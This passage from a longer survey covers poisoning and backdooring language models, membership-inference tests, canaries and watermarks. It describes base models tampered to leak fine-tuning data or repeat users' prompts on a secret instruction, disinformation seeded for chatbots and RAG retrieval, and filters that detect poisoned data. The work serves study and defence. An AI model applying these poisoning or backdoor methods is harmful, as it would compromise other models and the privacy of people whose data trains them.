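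If other sites quote or reproduce a planted text, a test can give a false positive because the model may have learned the text from those copies. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) discusses proposals to count such near-copies as members too. Published accounts of the experiment can cause the same problem. Anthropic printed its trigger phrase in a public summary, and the German technology site heise repeated it in *Data Poison in LLMs*. A later model could react oddly to the phrase because it trained on these articles, even if it never saw any of the poisoned documents.

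A chatbot that searches the web can find a planted page while answering a question and repeat its content. The behavioural check will then look positive even if the page was never in the training data. Measuring the model's own log-probabilities with search turned off avoids this, but people who study commercial chatbots often can see only the chatbot's answers.

### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute of this kind is about Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the network was flooding the web with these claims so that language models would use them. NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, according to the Czech blog post *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik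 and Knižní kočka, 2026).

heise connected the network to the 250-document study, arguing that such campaigns could do immense damage if so few documents have an effect. But the study tested whether a model would write gibberish after a rare phrase. On a question about the war in Ukraine, a planted claim has to compete with a great deal of other text. The experiment by Graf and colleagues is closer to this situation, and most of the planted preference disappeared after instruction tuning.

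Other researchers point to live search and gaps in news coverage. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes topics that mainstream outlets barely cover, so a chatbot's search finds mainly sites that promote the false claim. The organization commissioned tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Because the tests deliberately used topics with little other coverage, the results are weak evidence of how the models answer ordinary questions.

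The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models. According to the Ukrainian news site in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation, while 52% directly refuted them. In one case, a Mistral model cited the organisation's own article as its source, which points to retrieval. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on apparently credible sites where chatbots will find it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means supplying a model with documents found by a search.)

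In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) found that leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, even when asked about claims the Kremlin was promoting. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher earlier figures mainly to audits that asked a few models a small number of questions.

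The audits used different questions and different definitions of repetition, so their percentages don't measure the same thing. They also measure what chatbots say, which does not establish that Pravda's pages were in the training data. A better test would ask a model the same questions with web search on and off. If a claim appeared only with search on, retrieval would be the likely cause. If it also appeared with search off, the model probably learned it in training, but perhaps from another site that repeated it.

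If a model repeats a claim it found through search, the search service can exclude the site, and GDI suggests a regularly updated exclusion list for sites attributed to hostile states. But blocking a site will not remove a claim the model learned in training.

### What defenders gain

Someone who plants documents has to test the finished model to find out whether the planting worked. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. The developer can also search the training data for a suspicious phrase, while the planter has to infer whether it is there.

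When a company runs the model on its own servers, a planter's tests may leave evidence. Many prompts that repeat one odd phrase, or alternate it with close variants, are unusual and could reveal the trigger. The company could then search its training data for that phrase. It is unknown how often this monitoring would catch a planter, and ordinary researchers may send similar prompts.

Such monitoring is impossible once a developer publishes the weights, and it can't stop someone who plants documents and never checks the result. Graf and colleagues therefore recommend acting earlier, for example by filtering user comments separately from the main text of a page and flagging pages where new comments appear between two crawls.

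A developer who finds a suspicious batch of data might fine-tune a small model on it to see the data's effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can be misleading. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt in this set contained the same user name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction and in response to prompts without the name, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none without it.

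Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast. The name was always present in the poisoned set, so training on that set alone did not require the model to connect German with the name in particular. They observed the effect in small models and under particular conditions, and it was strong only when the clean data closely resembled the poison. Even so, a developer should test a suspicious batch both on its own and with the clean data it would accompany in training.

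## Planted secrets that prove a model was trained on a text

An owner who accuses a company of training on a document needs to know how often the same evidence would arise by chance. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that ordinary membership inference cannot estimate this rate for a commercial model.

Measuring it for a single document would mean training many models without that document, using the company's own data and methods. Outsiders don't know what those are and couldn't afford to repeat the training. The KTH group could build a near-perfect comparison for OLMo 2 only because AI2 had published everything needed to rerun the training.

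Testing the one available model on other documents does not solve the problem. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain text predict it perfectly, but none of them predicts any other unseen text well. A loss test would wrongly identify that text as training data for half of these models, yet the error rate estimated from other unseen texts would be zero. The example is contrived, but an investigator with a single model cannot rule it out.

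Some researchers compare documents published just before a model's cutoff date with documents published just after it. This removes most differences due to publication date, but the developer may have collected that source months before the cutoff. The "before" documents would then be missing from the training data too, and the test would find nothing even if the developer had used the owner's older work.

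Unpublished drafts have a different weakness, which is that the test can flag books that were never in the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could just as easily have drawn "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still predict the published text better than a copy with the name changed, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter.

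These objections concern the use of membership inference as proof. An owner can still use a test with an unknown error rate to decide where to look, and Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in research where the experimenters control the training. As proof, they accept three kinds of evidence: random canaries, watermarked data and long passages extracted from the model.

### The canary rank test

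Suppose an owner writes down 1,000 random strings, publishes one of them, chosen at random, inside a document, and keeps the other 999 private. Later the owner measures a model's loss on all 1,000 and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the published string, its rank is a matter of luck. The chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it comes in the top ten is 1 in 100. In general, with *N* equally likely strings,

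chance of a false alarm when accepting the top *k* ranks ≤ *k*/*N*

The owner doesn't need to know the training data, because the test's randomness comes from the owner's draw. A model that never trained on the planted string may still score some meaningless strings higher than others, but only one of the 1,000 can rank first, and the owner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing it.

The calculation requires a truly random draw and a string that does not influence other pages. A meaningless code hidden in a web page meets the second condition fairly well because few people will see it or write about it.

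Getting a model to remember the string is harder. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied this in BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data contained many hashes, which are random-looking codes that programs compute from files. The researchers treated these hashes as if someone had planted them, and compared the model's loss on them with its loss on fresh random codes. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data.

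*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test collections that are already public. The researchers took 100 hashes, shortened links or similar codes from each collection and generated 127 alternatives in the same format for each one. Across three Pythia models and OLMo 7B, every collection from the training data gave a p-value of 0.0031 or less, while the lowest for held-out collections was 0.066. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model had not trained on the data.

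Pooling was essential because the loss test on single codes from the Pile had an AUC of only 0.586 on the largest Pythia model. The alternatives also had to match the format of the originals exactly, since generating them with the wrong letter case made non-members look like members. The hash of a popular file may also appear on many sites, so a positive result does not necessarily mean that the model was trained on the owner's collection.

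### Watermarks and extracted passages

A watermark spreads the owner's random choice through the whole text. In a common version, a language model paraphrases the documents before publication. At each position, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as "green", and the paraphrasing model favours green tokens. A model trained on the result learns a slight preference for the same tokens, which anyone with the key can measure.

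Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, found that the usual formula for the false-alarm rate can be wrong, because some keys happen to score high on a model that was never trained on the watermarked text. So they ranked the real key against many unused keys, as in the canary test.

They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens that included watermarked documents about fictional events. After one pass over these documents, which made up about 0.005% of the tokens, the watermark was undetectable. It became clear only in models trained from scratch that saw the documents about 8 or 16 times. Collection-level tests based on loss worked almost perfectly even after one pass, but they needed matched non-members or reference models and could not guarantee a false-alarm rate. The watermark test can guarantee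 that rate but is much less sensitive.

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, by Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), describes a watermark that an owner can detect from a model's ordinary answers. They randomly chose 250 pairs of common words and edited 1,000 exam questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. After fine-tuning a model on the questions, they asked it to write 20,000 new ones and checked whether the secret pairs appeared together more often than other pairs. The test detected the watermark at the 5% level in 58 of 60 runs. They tried the method only in fine-tuning. When the marked questions made up 0.7% of the fine-tuning tokens, only the two larger of the four models gave a significant result.

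Extraction needs no preparation by the owner. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a false alarm as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a passage has 50 tokens with two equally plausible choices for each, there are about 10^15 possible continuations, so even a million prompts would leave a chance of about one in a billion. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real passage exactly, so such estimates are only good to within orders of magnitude. Most training documents also can't be extracted.

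### Winter Soldier: a secret that appears in no document

A developer can find a canary string in the training data, and can also stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. In *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026), researchers from Meta and École polytechnique avoided both problems by teaching a model a secret that none of the planted texts contained.

The secret consists of a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. The researchers used their own model to optimise a set of planted texts so that training on them would push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret. They mixed these texts into ordinary data and trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on it from scratch. They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most probable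 next tokens.

The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value was 1.09 × 10^-55, roughly what 17 correct tokens out of 20 would give. A Min-K% test on 1,000 ordinary training samples from the same experiment had a p-value of 0.025. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and in the examples shown they gave the secret response only to the secret prompt.

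Smaller models learned less of the secret. In a test with five-token responses, the model with 1.4 billion parameters had every token among its top 20 predictions, the one with 360 million had 80% of them, and the one with 135 million had 20%. Having one token of the five in the top 20 has about a 0.2% probability of happening by luck, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than a probability of 10^-55. Further training on a billion clean tokens left all three scores unchanged. That training used the same kind of web text as before, so it does not show whether a model would retain the secret after the post-training that turns it into an assistant.

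As in the 250-document study, the amount of planted text mattered more than its share of the training data. When the researchers doubled the training data twice, from 5 to 20 billion tokens, and kept the number of planted tokens constant, the 360-million-parameter model's score fell only from 25% to 20%. They estimated that around 120,000 planted tokens are needed.

### The binomial test

The false-alarm rate is calculated from the number of hits. Suppose the secret response has ten tokens, the model's vocabulary has 50,000, and a token is a hit if it is among the model's top 20 predictions at that position. If the model never trained on the planted texts, each randomly drawn token has a 20 in 50,000 chance, or 0.0004, of being a hit. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a heavily biased coin.

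The chance of exactly five hits is the number of ways to choose five positions out of ten, multiplied by the chance of a hit at each of the five and a miss at each of the others:

252 × 0.0004^5 × 0.9996^5 ≈ 2.6 × 10^-15

Six or more hits are so much less likely that they do not change the rounded figure. A single hit would occur by luck about once in 250 tests, and two or more about seven times in a million tests.

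All of this depends on the owner drawing the response at random, independently of the model. If the owner chose a familiar phrase, a model could predict it without having seen any planted text. If the owner chose the response after looking at the model's predictions, the test could make any model appear to have been trained on the text. A court or an auditor would therefore want a dated, sealed record of the secret made before publication. An owner who planted 1,000 secrets and reported only the best result would have to correct for the other 999.

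If the secret was properly drawn, a p-value of 10^-55 rules out coincidence but not other explanations. The secret may have leaked, the software may have a bug, or the planted texts may have reached the developer by an unexpected route. These are much more likely than 10^-55, so extra zeros in the p-value add little to the case.

### One tool for owners and poisoners

A poisoner can use the same method as an owner by including texts that teach a secret among the harmful documents, then querying the finished model to learn whether the batch was collected. The same statistical test applies, so it has a known false-positive rate, which the checks on the 250-document backdoor lacked.

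This confirmation shows only that the model trained on enough of the texts carrying the secret. A developer's filters might have let those texts through but removed the harmful documents, or the model might have trained on the harmful documents without its behaviour changing. The researchers planted only harmless secrets, but they warn that others could use indirect poisoning to give a model biases or vulnerabilities.

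### Filtering, deduplication and paraphrasing

The planted texts in *Winter Soldier* are undisguised jumbles of words. A standard quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every one as low quality, so a developer using it as a filter would have removed them all. *LexiMark* (2025) describes random canary strings as similarly easy for a human reader or a simple filter to find. A developer who deletes such texts protects the model from poisoning but also destroys an owner's evidence, perhaps without knowing it was there.

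Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, particularly threatens canaries because models usually need to see them many times. *Winter Soldier* presents indirect poisoning as a way around this, since the secret itself never appears in the data, but the planted texts were still repeated. In the experiments on dataset size, a single secret had about 16,000 tokens of distinct planted text and about 150,000 planted tokens in total, so each text must have appeared about nine times. Removing exact copies would have left far fewer than the 120,000 tokens the paper describes as necessary. The paper reports no test on deduplicated data.

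Paraphrasing would destroy a random string, and probably a text whose effect depends on its exact tokens. The word-pair watermark withstands light editing. Huang and colleagues could still detect it at the 1% level on all three sets of questions after deleting 20 or 30% of the words. They do not claim it would survive full rewriting, and they cite a proof that no watermark can withstand arbitrary rewriting.

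Weinberg (2026) claims in *SIGIL* that planted canaries can withstand paraphrasing. The paper describes five kinds of inconspicuous canary, including rare words, invented claims and comments in computer code. It reports an AUC of 0.892 over 36,000 trials, and 0.864 when a developer paraphrases everything. But these trials are simulations, and Weinberg trained no language model on the canaries. The simulator draws scores from bell curves, raises the average for "trained" models according to a formula, and represents full paraphrasing with an assumed survival rate of 31%. The result therefore follows from the assumptions and is not evidence that a real model would remember a paraphrased canary.

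SIGIL's false-alarm rate is also harder to guarantee than that of a rank test. SIGIL compares the model's log-probabilities on canary queries with those on "matched controls", and the calculation is correct only if both would be equally predictable to a model that was not trained on the text. The owner can ensure this by drawing the canary at random, but has to argue for it when the canary is an invented claim about network security.

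### What the owner must be able to see

The methods require different kinds of access to the suspect model:

| Method | What the owner needs from the model | Where researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Canary rank test | Loss on supplied text | BLOOM-176B, for hashes that occurred at least 90 times |
| Green-token watermark | Top prediction at each position of a supplied text | Models with 1.7 billion parameters, most clearly after repeated passes |
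| Secret prompt and response | The 20 most probable next tokens | Models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
| Word-pair watermark | Generated text only | Fine-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters |

Closed services may rule out some of these tests. *Winter Soldier* cites an OpenAI setting that returns up to 20 probable tokens for each output position. Huang and colleagues note that Anthropic provides neither next-token predictions nor the tokenizer for Claude, which leaves only methods that work from generated text.

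The tokenizer matters because the binomial test assumes that the owner drew the response tokens uniformly at random from the suspect model's own vocabulary. When the researchers trained a model that used Llama 3's tokenizer on texts optimised for a different tokenizer, 59% of the response tokens were still among the model's top 20 predictions. The model had learned the secret, but the test's false-alarm rate was no longer exact, because random tokens from one vocabulary are not uniformly random after conversion to another.

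### Copies on other sites

Copies on other sites can also mislead these tests, because even a perfect result does not show where the developer got the planted material. *Winter Soldier* tested a similar case by moving its planted texts into a different dataset. Detection worked just as well, although the model had never trained on the dataset the texts were meant to protect.

A planted secret still avoids the Harry Potter problem. A model can learn a hero's name from reviews and fan pages without training on the book, but those pages will not contain a random code that nobody noticed. The code spreads only when the text containing it is copied, and an owner can partly trace the copying by giving each licensee or website a different code. The test would then indicate which version the developer trained on, but not who passed it on.

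## Poisoning that strengthens or falsifies a membership test

Membership tests usually treat the base model and training data as fixed, but someone who can tamper with either can change the result. Tampering with the base model can make its users' fine-tuning data far easier to detect, and poisoning the training data can make a test give the wrong answer.

### A base model built to leak

Companies often download a base model from a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can upload one. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that a dishonest publisher could exploit this by uploading a model with altered weights. After a company fine-tunes the model on clean private data and offers the result as a service, the publisher queries the service to run a membership test. Wen and colleagues call the alteration a privacy backdoor, although it has no trigger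 and isn't meant to change the model's answers.

The publisher in this scenario has a set of target texts and wants to know which ones the company used. Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it on all the targets until it memorises them, and mixes in ordinary text to preserve its general quality. If a target is in the company's data, fine-tuning reinforces the model's memory of it and the loss stays low. The model tends to forget the other targets, so their loss rises. The method may also help by giving all the targets a similar starting loss, because the loss test's main weakness was that some texts are more predictable than others.

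Wen and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles mixed with personal records from the open ai4Privacy dataset, repeating each record ten times. With an ordinary base model, the loss test caught 4.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, though the paper's discussion describes this as almost 0%. With the tampered model, it caught 87.4%. If 5% of the candidates were members, the share of flagged records that are members would rise from about 21% to 82%. The company would have had little reason to suspect tampering, because the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text after fine-tuning was 3.19 in both cases.

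The publisher doesn't even need the exact texts. The test also caught 66.4% of members among ai4Privacy records that the publisher had not targeted.

For CLIP, a model that links images with text, Wen and colleagues instead raised the loss on the targets before release. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss sharply for members, while it stays high for non-members. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the share of members identified rose from 18.8% to 50.3%, but the released model's accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Raising the loss brought no comparable gain in language models, perhaps because it is hard to push their loss as high.

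### Forget to Flourish and PreCurious

*Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the publisher holds the candidate texts, but here the publisher trains the model to predict noisy copies of those texts badly. This reverses a standard remedy for overfitting, which is to train on noisy copies alongside the originals, so it should make the model overfit more when it is later trained on the originals.

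Poisoning raised the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate from 19.2% to 61.6% in Llama-2-7B, fully fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and personal records. Perplexity in this experiment also rose, from 9.15 to 11.03. Rashid and colleagues call the change in model quality negligible, but a developer with an unpoisoned model for comparison might well notice this increase.

They also reran the method of Wen and colleagues on Llama-2 with news abstracts, and it barely helped. It caught 9.6% of members, compared with 8.2% for the loss test on an ordinary model, and its AUC was slightly lower. They attribute this to the model overfitting to the non-members too. They don't report rerunning it on personal records, where the original gain was largest, so the two results don't directly conflict. But the jump to 87% evidently depends on the model and the kind of text.

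*PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) assumes less knowledge. The publisher has none of the company's texts, so it trains the base model on similar ones, such as other medical abstracts. An ordinary model would use the early passes of the company's fine-tuning to learn what medical abstracts are like. This model has already learned that, so more of the training goes into memorising particular abstracts. The publisher can also recommend a fine-tuning method, which many users will adopt. For companies that stop training once the model reaches a certain quality, the publisher can release a weakened model that needs more passes to get there.

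When GPT-2 was fine-tuned on PubMed abstracts with LoRA, the basic version raised the share of members caught from 26.6% to 52.7%. With adapters, which also train only small added modules, the share rose from 11.5% to 92.3%. The gain depended on having a reference model. On the Enron emails, a test using loss alone had an AUC of 0.553 with the altered model and 0.550 with an ordinary one. But the released model can serve as the reference, so anyone who downloads it could run the stronger test.

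The altered model also predicted new abstracts better after fine-tuning, which would give a company a reason to choose it. Honest publishers routinely adapt models to a field in much the same way and may unintentionally increase leakage.

### How realistic the threat is

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, note that nobody has yet verified whether Wen and colleagues' method works on larger models, and that a stronger alteration is easier to detect. They also tested a different attack, which edits a model's weights to change its behaviour, and found that techniques that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern ones.

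A related attack does work on newer and larger models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, tested it on Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The publisher of the base model trains it to repeat prompts from its training data when given a secret instruction. After a company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the company's own prompts. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 prompts word for word, and up to 94.9% when the publisher knew their opening words.

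This attack extracts training data, so the publisher needs neither candidate texts nor log-probabilities. It depends on a common default in fine-tuning software, which computes the loss on users' prompts as well as on the answers. Training on the answers alone should weaken it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried other defences, including longer fine-tuning and differential privacy, but none stopped the attack without making the model much less useful.

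These are laboratory demonstrations, and a real attacker would also have to get a company to use the altered model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user might mistype a model's name, install a package posing as a newer version, or download from a hacked repository. An attacker could also tamper with the training software. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes a supplier whose training code makes the finished model leak membership information, much like the secret-key procedure of Yeom and colleagues.

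### What protects the user of a downloaded model

Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its checksum changes. This exposes a tampered copy of a well-known model, but it doesn't help if the original publisher is dishonest.

LoRA gives less protection here than Ilić and colleagues found with an untampered GPT-2. With the tampered GPT-Neo, it reduced the share of members identified from 87.4% to 32.6%, still far above the 4.9% for full fine-tuning of an untampered model. A variant that also stores the base model's weights at 4-bit precision reduced the share to 4.9%, with some loss of model quality. Returning only the five most probable tokens at each position left the share at 44.8%.

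Differential privacy offers the strongest protection against membership tests. It limits the true-positive rate for any base model, provided that the publisher altered the model without access to the private data. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their altered GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, differential privacy at ε = 1 reduced the attack's AUC from 0.998 to 0.548. Differential privacy usually also makes the model's predictions worse. When Rashid and colleagues used ε = 10, no version of their attack caught more than 3.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, but perplexity rose from about 67 to 101.

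Liu and colleagues also report that, at ε = 0.05, a publisher who held a redacted copy of the fine-tuning data could recover three email addresses. This does not necessarily contradict the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers one record at a time and an address can occur in many emails.

Before fine-tuning, a company can also compare the downloaded model's loss on the company's records with that of an unrelated model. The downloaded model should have a suspiciously low loss on texts that its publisher made it memorise. This check would miss the PreCurious attack, in which the publisher never trains on the private records. Testing the fine-tuned model before release, with similar records held back from training as non-members, would reveal leakage from any of these causes.

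### What counts as a member

A text on the web often exists in many slightly different copies. If a model trained on an article with two words changed, it isn't obvious whether the original article is a member. Some researchers propose counting a text as a member if the training data contains anything sufficiently close to it.

The answer depends heavily on what "close" means. Mangaokar and colleagues compared four definitions: an exact copy, a shared run of seven tokens, a similar meaning as measured by another model, and a limited number of edits. The seven-token rule is so broad that, given the overlap in wording that Duan and colleagues found, it would count nearly every arXiv non-member as a member.

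### Poisoning that reverses the answer

Mangaokar and colleagues showed that poisoned data can exploit the difference between how membership is defined and what a membership test responds to. To make a non-member look like a member, they inserted texts that fell just outside the definition but affected the model much as copies of the non-member would. To hide a member, they replaced it with a text that still met the definition but taught the model little about the original.

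They fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B for one pass on 100,000 background texts from Wikipedia and 500 test records, which they call canaries, and held out another 500 canaries as non-members. They used one poisoned text for each member and ten for each non-member. The table gives the AUC of five membership tests on ai4Privacy records, before and after poisoning.

| Test | Seven-token run | Exact copy | Similar meaning | Few edits |
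|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.587 → 0.252 | 0.548 → 0.043 | 0.552 → 0.390 | 0.572 → 0.430 |
| Min-K% | 0.561 → 0.408 | 0.516 → 0.233 | 0.512 → 0.454 | 0.542 → 0.502 |
| Loss adjusted for compressibility | 0.564 → 0.375 | 0.521 → 0.115 | 0.562 → 0.484 | 0.539 → 0.470 |
| Comparison with altered text | 0.600 → 0.274 | 0.570 → 0.059 | 0.586 → 0.424 | 0.590 → 0.447 |
| Reference model | 0.647 → 0.089 | 0.625 → 0.022 | 0.632 → 0.281 | 0.642 → 0.337 |

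An AUC of 0.089 means that a random non-member scored higher than a random member 91% of the time. In principle, an investigator could reverse such a test and get good results, but only if they knew that someone had poisoned the data for every candidate.

The reference test was the best on clean data and the worst after poisoning under all four definitions. Mangaokar and colleagues proved that this follows a general pattern:

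advantage on clean data + advantage on poisoned data ≤ imitation error

The advantage is the gap between a test's average score when the text is a member and when it is not. The imitation error measures how much the poisoned texts' effect on the score differs from that of the texts they imitate. If they imitate perfectly, the error is zero and any advantage on clean data becomes at least as large a disadvantage on poisoned data, so a more sensitive test is easier to mislead.

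Poisoning also defeated a collection-level test, which pools evidence across texts. Under the seven-token definition, the p-value for members rose from 0.007 to 0.999 after poisoning. For non-members, it fell from 0.952 to below 0.001, which would look like strong evidence that the model was trained on them.

### Whether the tests or the definitions failed

Some of these errors count as errors only because of how membership is defined. Changing every seventh token of an article leaves no run of seven tokens in common with the original, but most readers would still call the result a copy, so a test that flags the original is arguably right. Even a crude method that dropped tokens at regular intervals lowered the reference test's AUC from 0.647 to 0.250.

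The same doubt applies to the hidden members. In the seven-token case, the poisoned text needed to share only one short run of tokens with the record it replaced. The original record was no longer in the training data, so a test that misses it is arguably not making an error. An outsider who can add pages but not remove them couldn't hide a document this way.

The exact-copy figures come entirely from false positives, because any replacement for an exact copy would no longer count as a member. They also come from comparing members that the model saw once with non-members that had ten near-copies each, which partly explains why the AUC fell almost to zero.

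False accusations are the more practical danger. Mangaokar and colleagues describe an author who plants altered passages from a novel online, so that a developer who excluded the book appears to have trained on it. Getting ten such texts into a pre-training dataset would take about 7,500 attempts, based on Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments. But Mangaokar and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and ten texts may have less effect in a much larger pre-training dataset.

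### Lookalikes of true members

Tests can make similar mistakes without poisoning. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) took images that a test had confidently flagged as members and searched another dataset for their closest lookalikes. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the likelihood-ratio attack's false-positive rate was 0.034% on ordinary non-members and about 32 times higher on the lookalikes. For some other tests and models, the rate rose several hundredfold or more.

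An error rate 32 times 0.034% is still only about 1.1%, so the attack left most lookalikes unflagged. The increase matters because an accuser would quote the lower rate. Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of flagged records and the accused company answers with lookalikes that everyone agrees it never used. If the test flags many of those too, the auditor's stated error rate loses credibility. They compare this with DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant population.

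They conclude that such tests can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably tell which record in the group it trained on. They studied image classifiers, but near-copies create the same difficulty for text, especially for documents that exist in several versions. Jiang, Liu and Koyejo point out in *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks* that existing evaluations do not remove near-copies at scale, either within or between the sets of members and non-members. The error rates from these evaluations are therefore a poor guide to disputes over near-copies.

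### Checking the base model and the data supply

A membership result is only as trustworthy as the base model and the data behind it. A tampered base model can lead an investigator to accuse the wrong company. When Rashid and colleagues reran Wen and colleagues' method, the loss was low even on target texts outside the fine-tuning data. A loss test might therefore implicate the company that fine-tuned the model, although only the base model's publisher had trained on those texts. Testing the base model too would show that it already predicted them unusually well. The investigator would need the exact file the company started from, because an untampered copy with the same name would give a misleading comparison.

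Near-copies are harder for an outsider to rule out. An investigator can search the web for them and include lookalikes written after the model's training among the non-members, but can't search deleted pages or private collections. A random canary avoids most accidental near-copies, though anyone who finds it can spread altered versions. The developer can search its own training data for exact and altered copies, provided it has kept a complete record.

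## Searching a model or its data for a planted backdoor

Someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can test for it directly, but a defender usually knows neither the trigger nor what it does, and may have no reason to suspect a backdoor. A developer who holds the training data can look for odd examples and remove them before training. A company that downloads a finished model has only the weights, so it has to find inputs that make the model behave strangely. An outside auditor often has only the weights too, and an attacker working at the developer could have deleted the poisoned data after training.

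### Filtering fine-tuning data

Some triggers are words that don't fit the text around them. ONION, a defence from 2021, deletes words that make a text much less predictable. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on question-answering data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. On WebQA, a set of factual questions, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word backdoor from 85% to 6%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the rate fell only from 99% to 93%, because no single word stood out.

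Other filters examine how a model processes each example. CUBE, from 2022, groups examples by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads:

1. Train a small model on the suspect data and record its activations for each example.
2. Group examples that have similar activations.
3. Keep the largest group and discard the others.

Poisoned examples tend to fall into the same group because they share a trigger and an unusual answer, even when their subjects differ. Grouping can fail if there are too few poisoned examples to form a group, or so many that they form the largest one. GraCeFul, a later method, instead groups examples by their gradients, meaning the change that training on each example would make to the model's weights.

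GradSentry avoids grouping and gives each example its own score. It computes the gradient for the model's output layer and splits it into independent directions, each with a strength. It then measures how evenly the total strength is spread over the 16 strongest directions. If *p*ⱼ is the share of direction *j* and *k* is the number of directions,

score = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

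The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if the strength is spread equally across all directions. With four directions, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a score of 0.12, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example scores high because the model has to learn the normal task and the link between trigger and response from it at once. They set the threshold at the dip in the distribution between low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

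The table compares the three methods on WebQA with the rare-word trigger. The last two columns are derived from the recall and F1 scores in the paper.

| Method | Poisoned examples caught | Flags that were right | Clean examples wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | 35% | about 20% |
| GraCeFul | 89% | almost 100% | almost none |
| GradSentry | 100% | 56% | about 9% |

False alarms are less serious here than in an accusation, because a developer can often discard some clean data without much harm. After GradSentry's filtering, the model answered 39.7% of WebQA questions correctly, compared with 39.4% without a filter. CUBE's false alarms did more harm in the test with the biblical style, where accuracy fell from 42.7% to 37.8%. If only 1% of the data were poisoned and GradSentry's false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 10% of the examples it flagged would actually be poisoned.

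GraCeFul missed 11% of the poisoned examples, yet the backdoor's success rate still fell to zero. This result may not hold for larger datasets, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If a dataset contained 1,000 poisoned examples, missing 11% would leave 110, more than the 50 to 90 that gave GPT-3.5-turbo a working backdoor.

GradSentry's perfect detection also needs testing on other kinds of backdoor, because all four attacks in the study added the same invitation to click a malicious link to the end of the normal answer. The output layer's gradient can't have more independent directions than the number of tokens the model is trained to predict. If the loss is calculated only on the answers, the gradient for a two-token answer has at most two independent directions, so the example must score low whatever the answer says. GradSentry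 may therefore be partly detecting longer answers, and it could do worse on a backdoor that replaces one short answer with another.

### Learning speed and tracing

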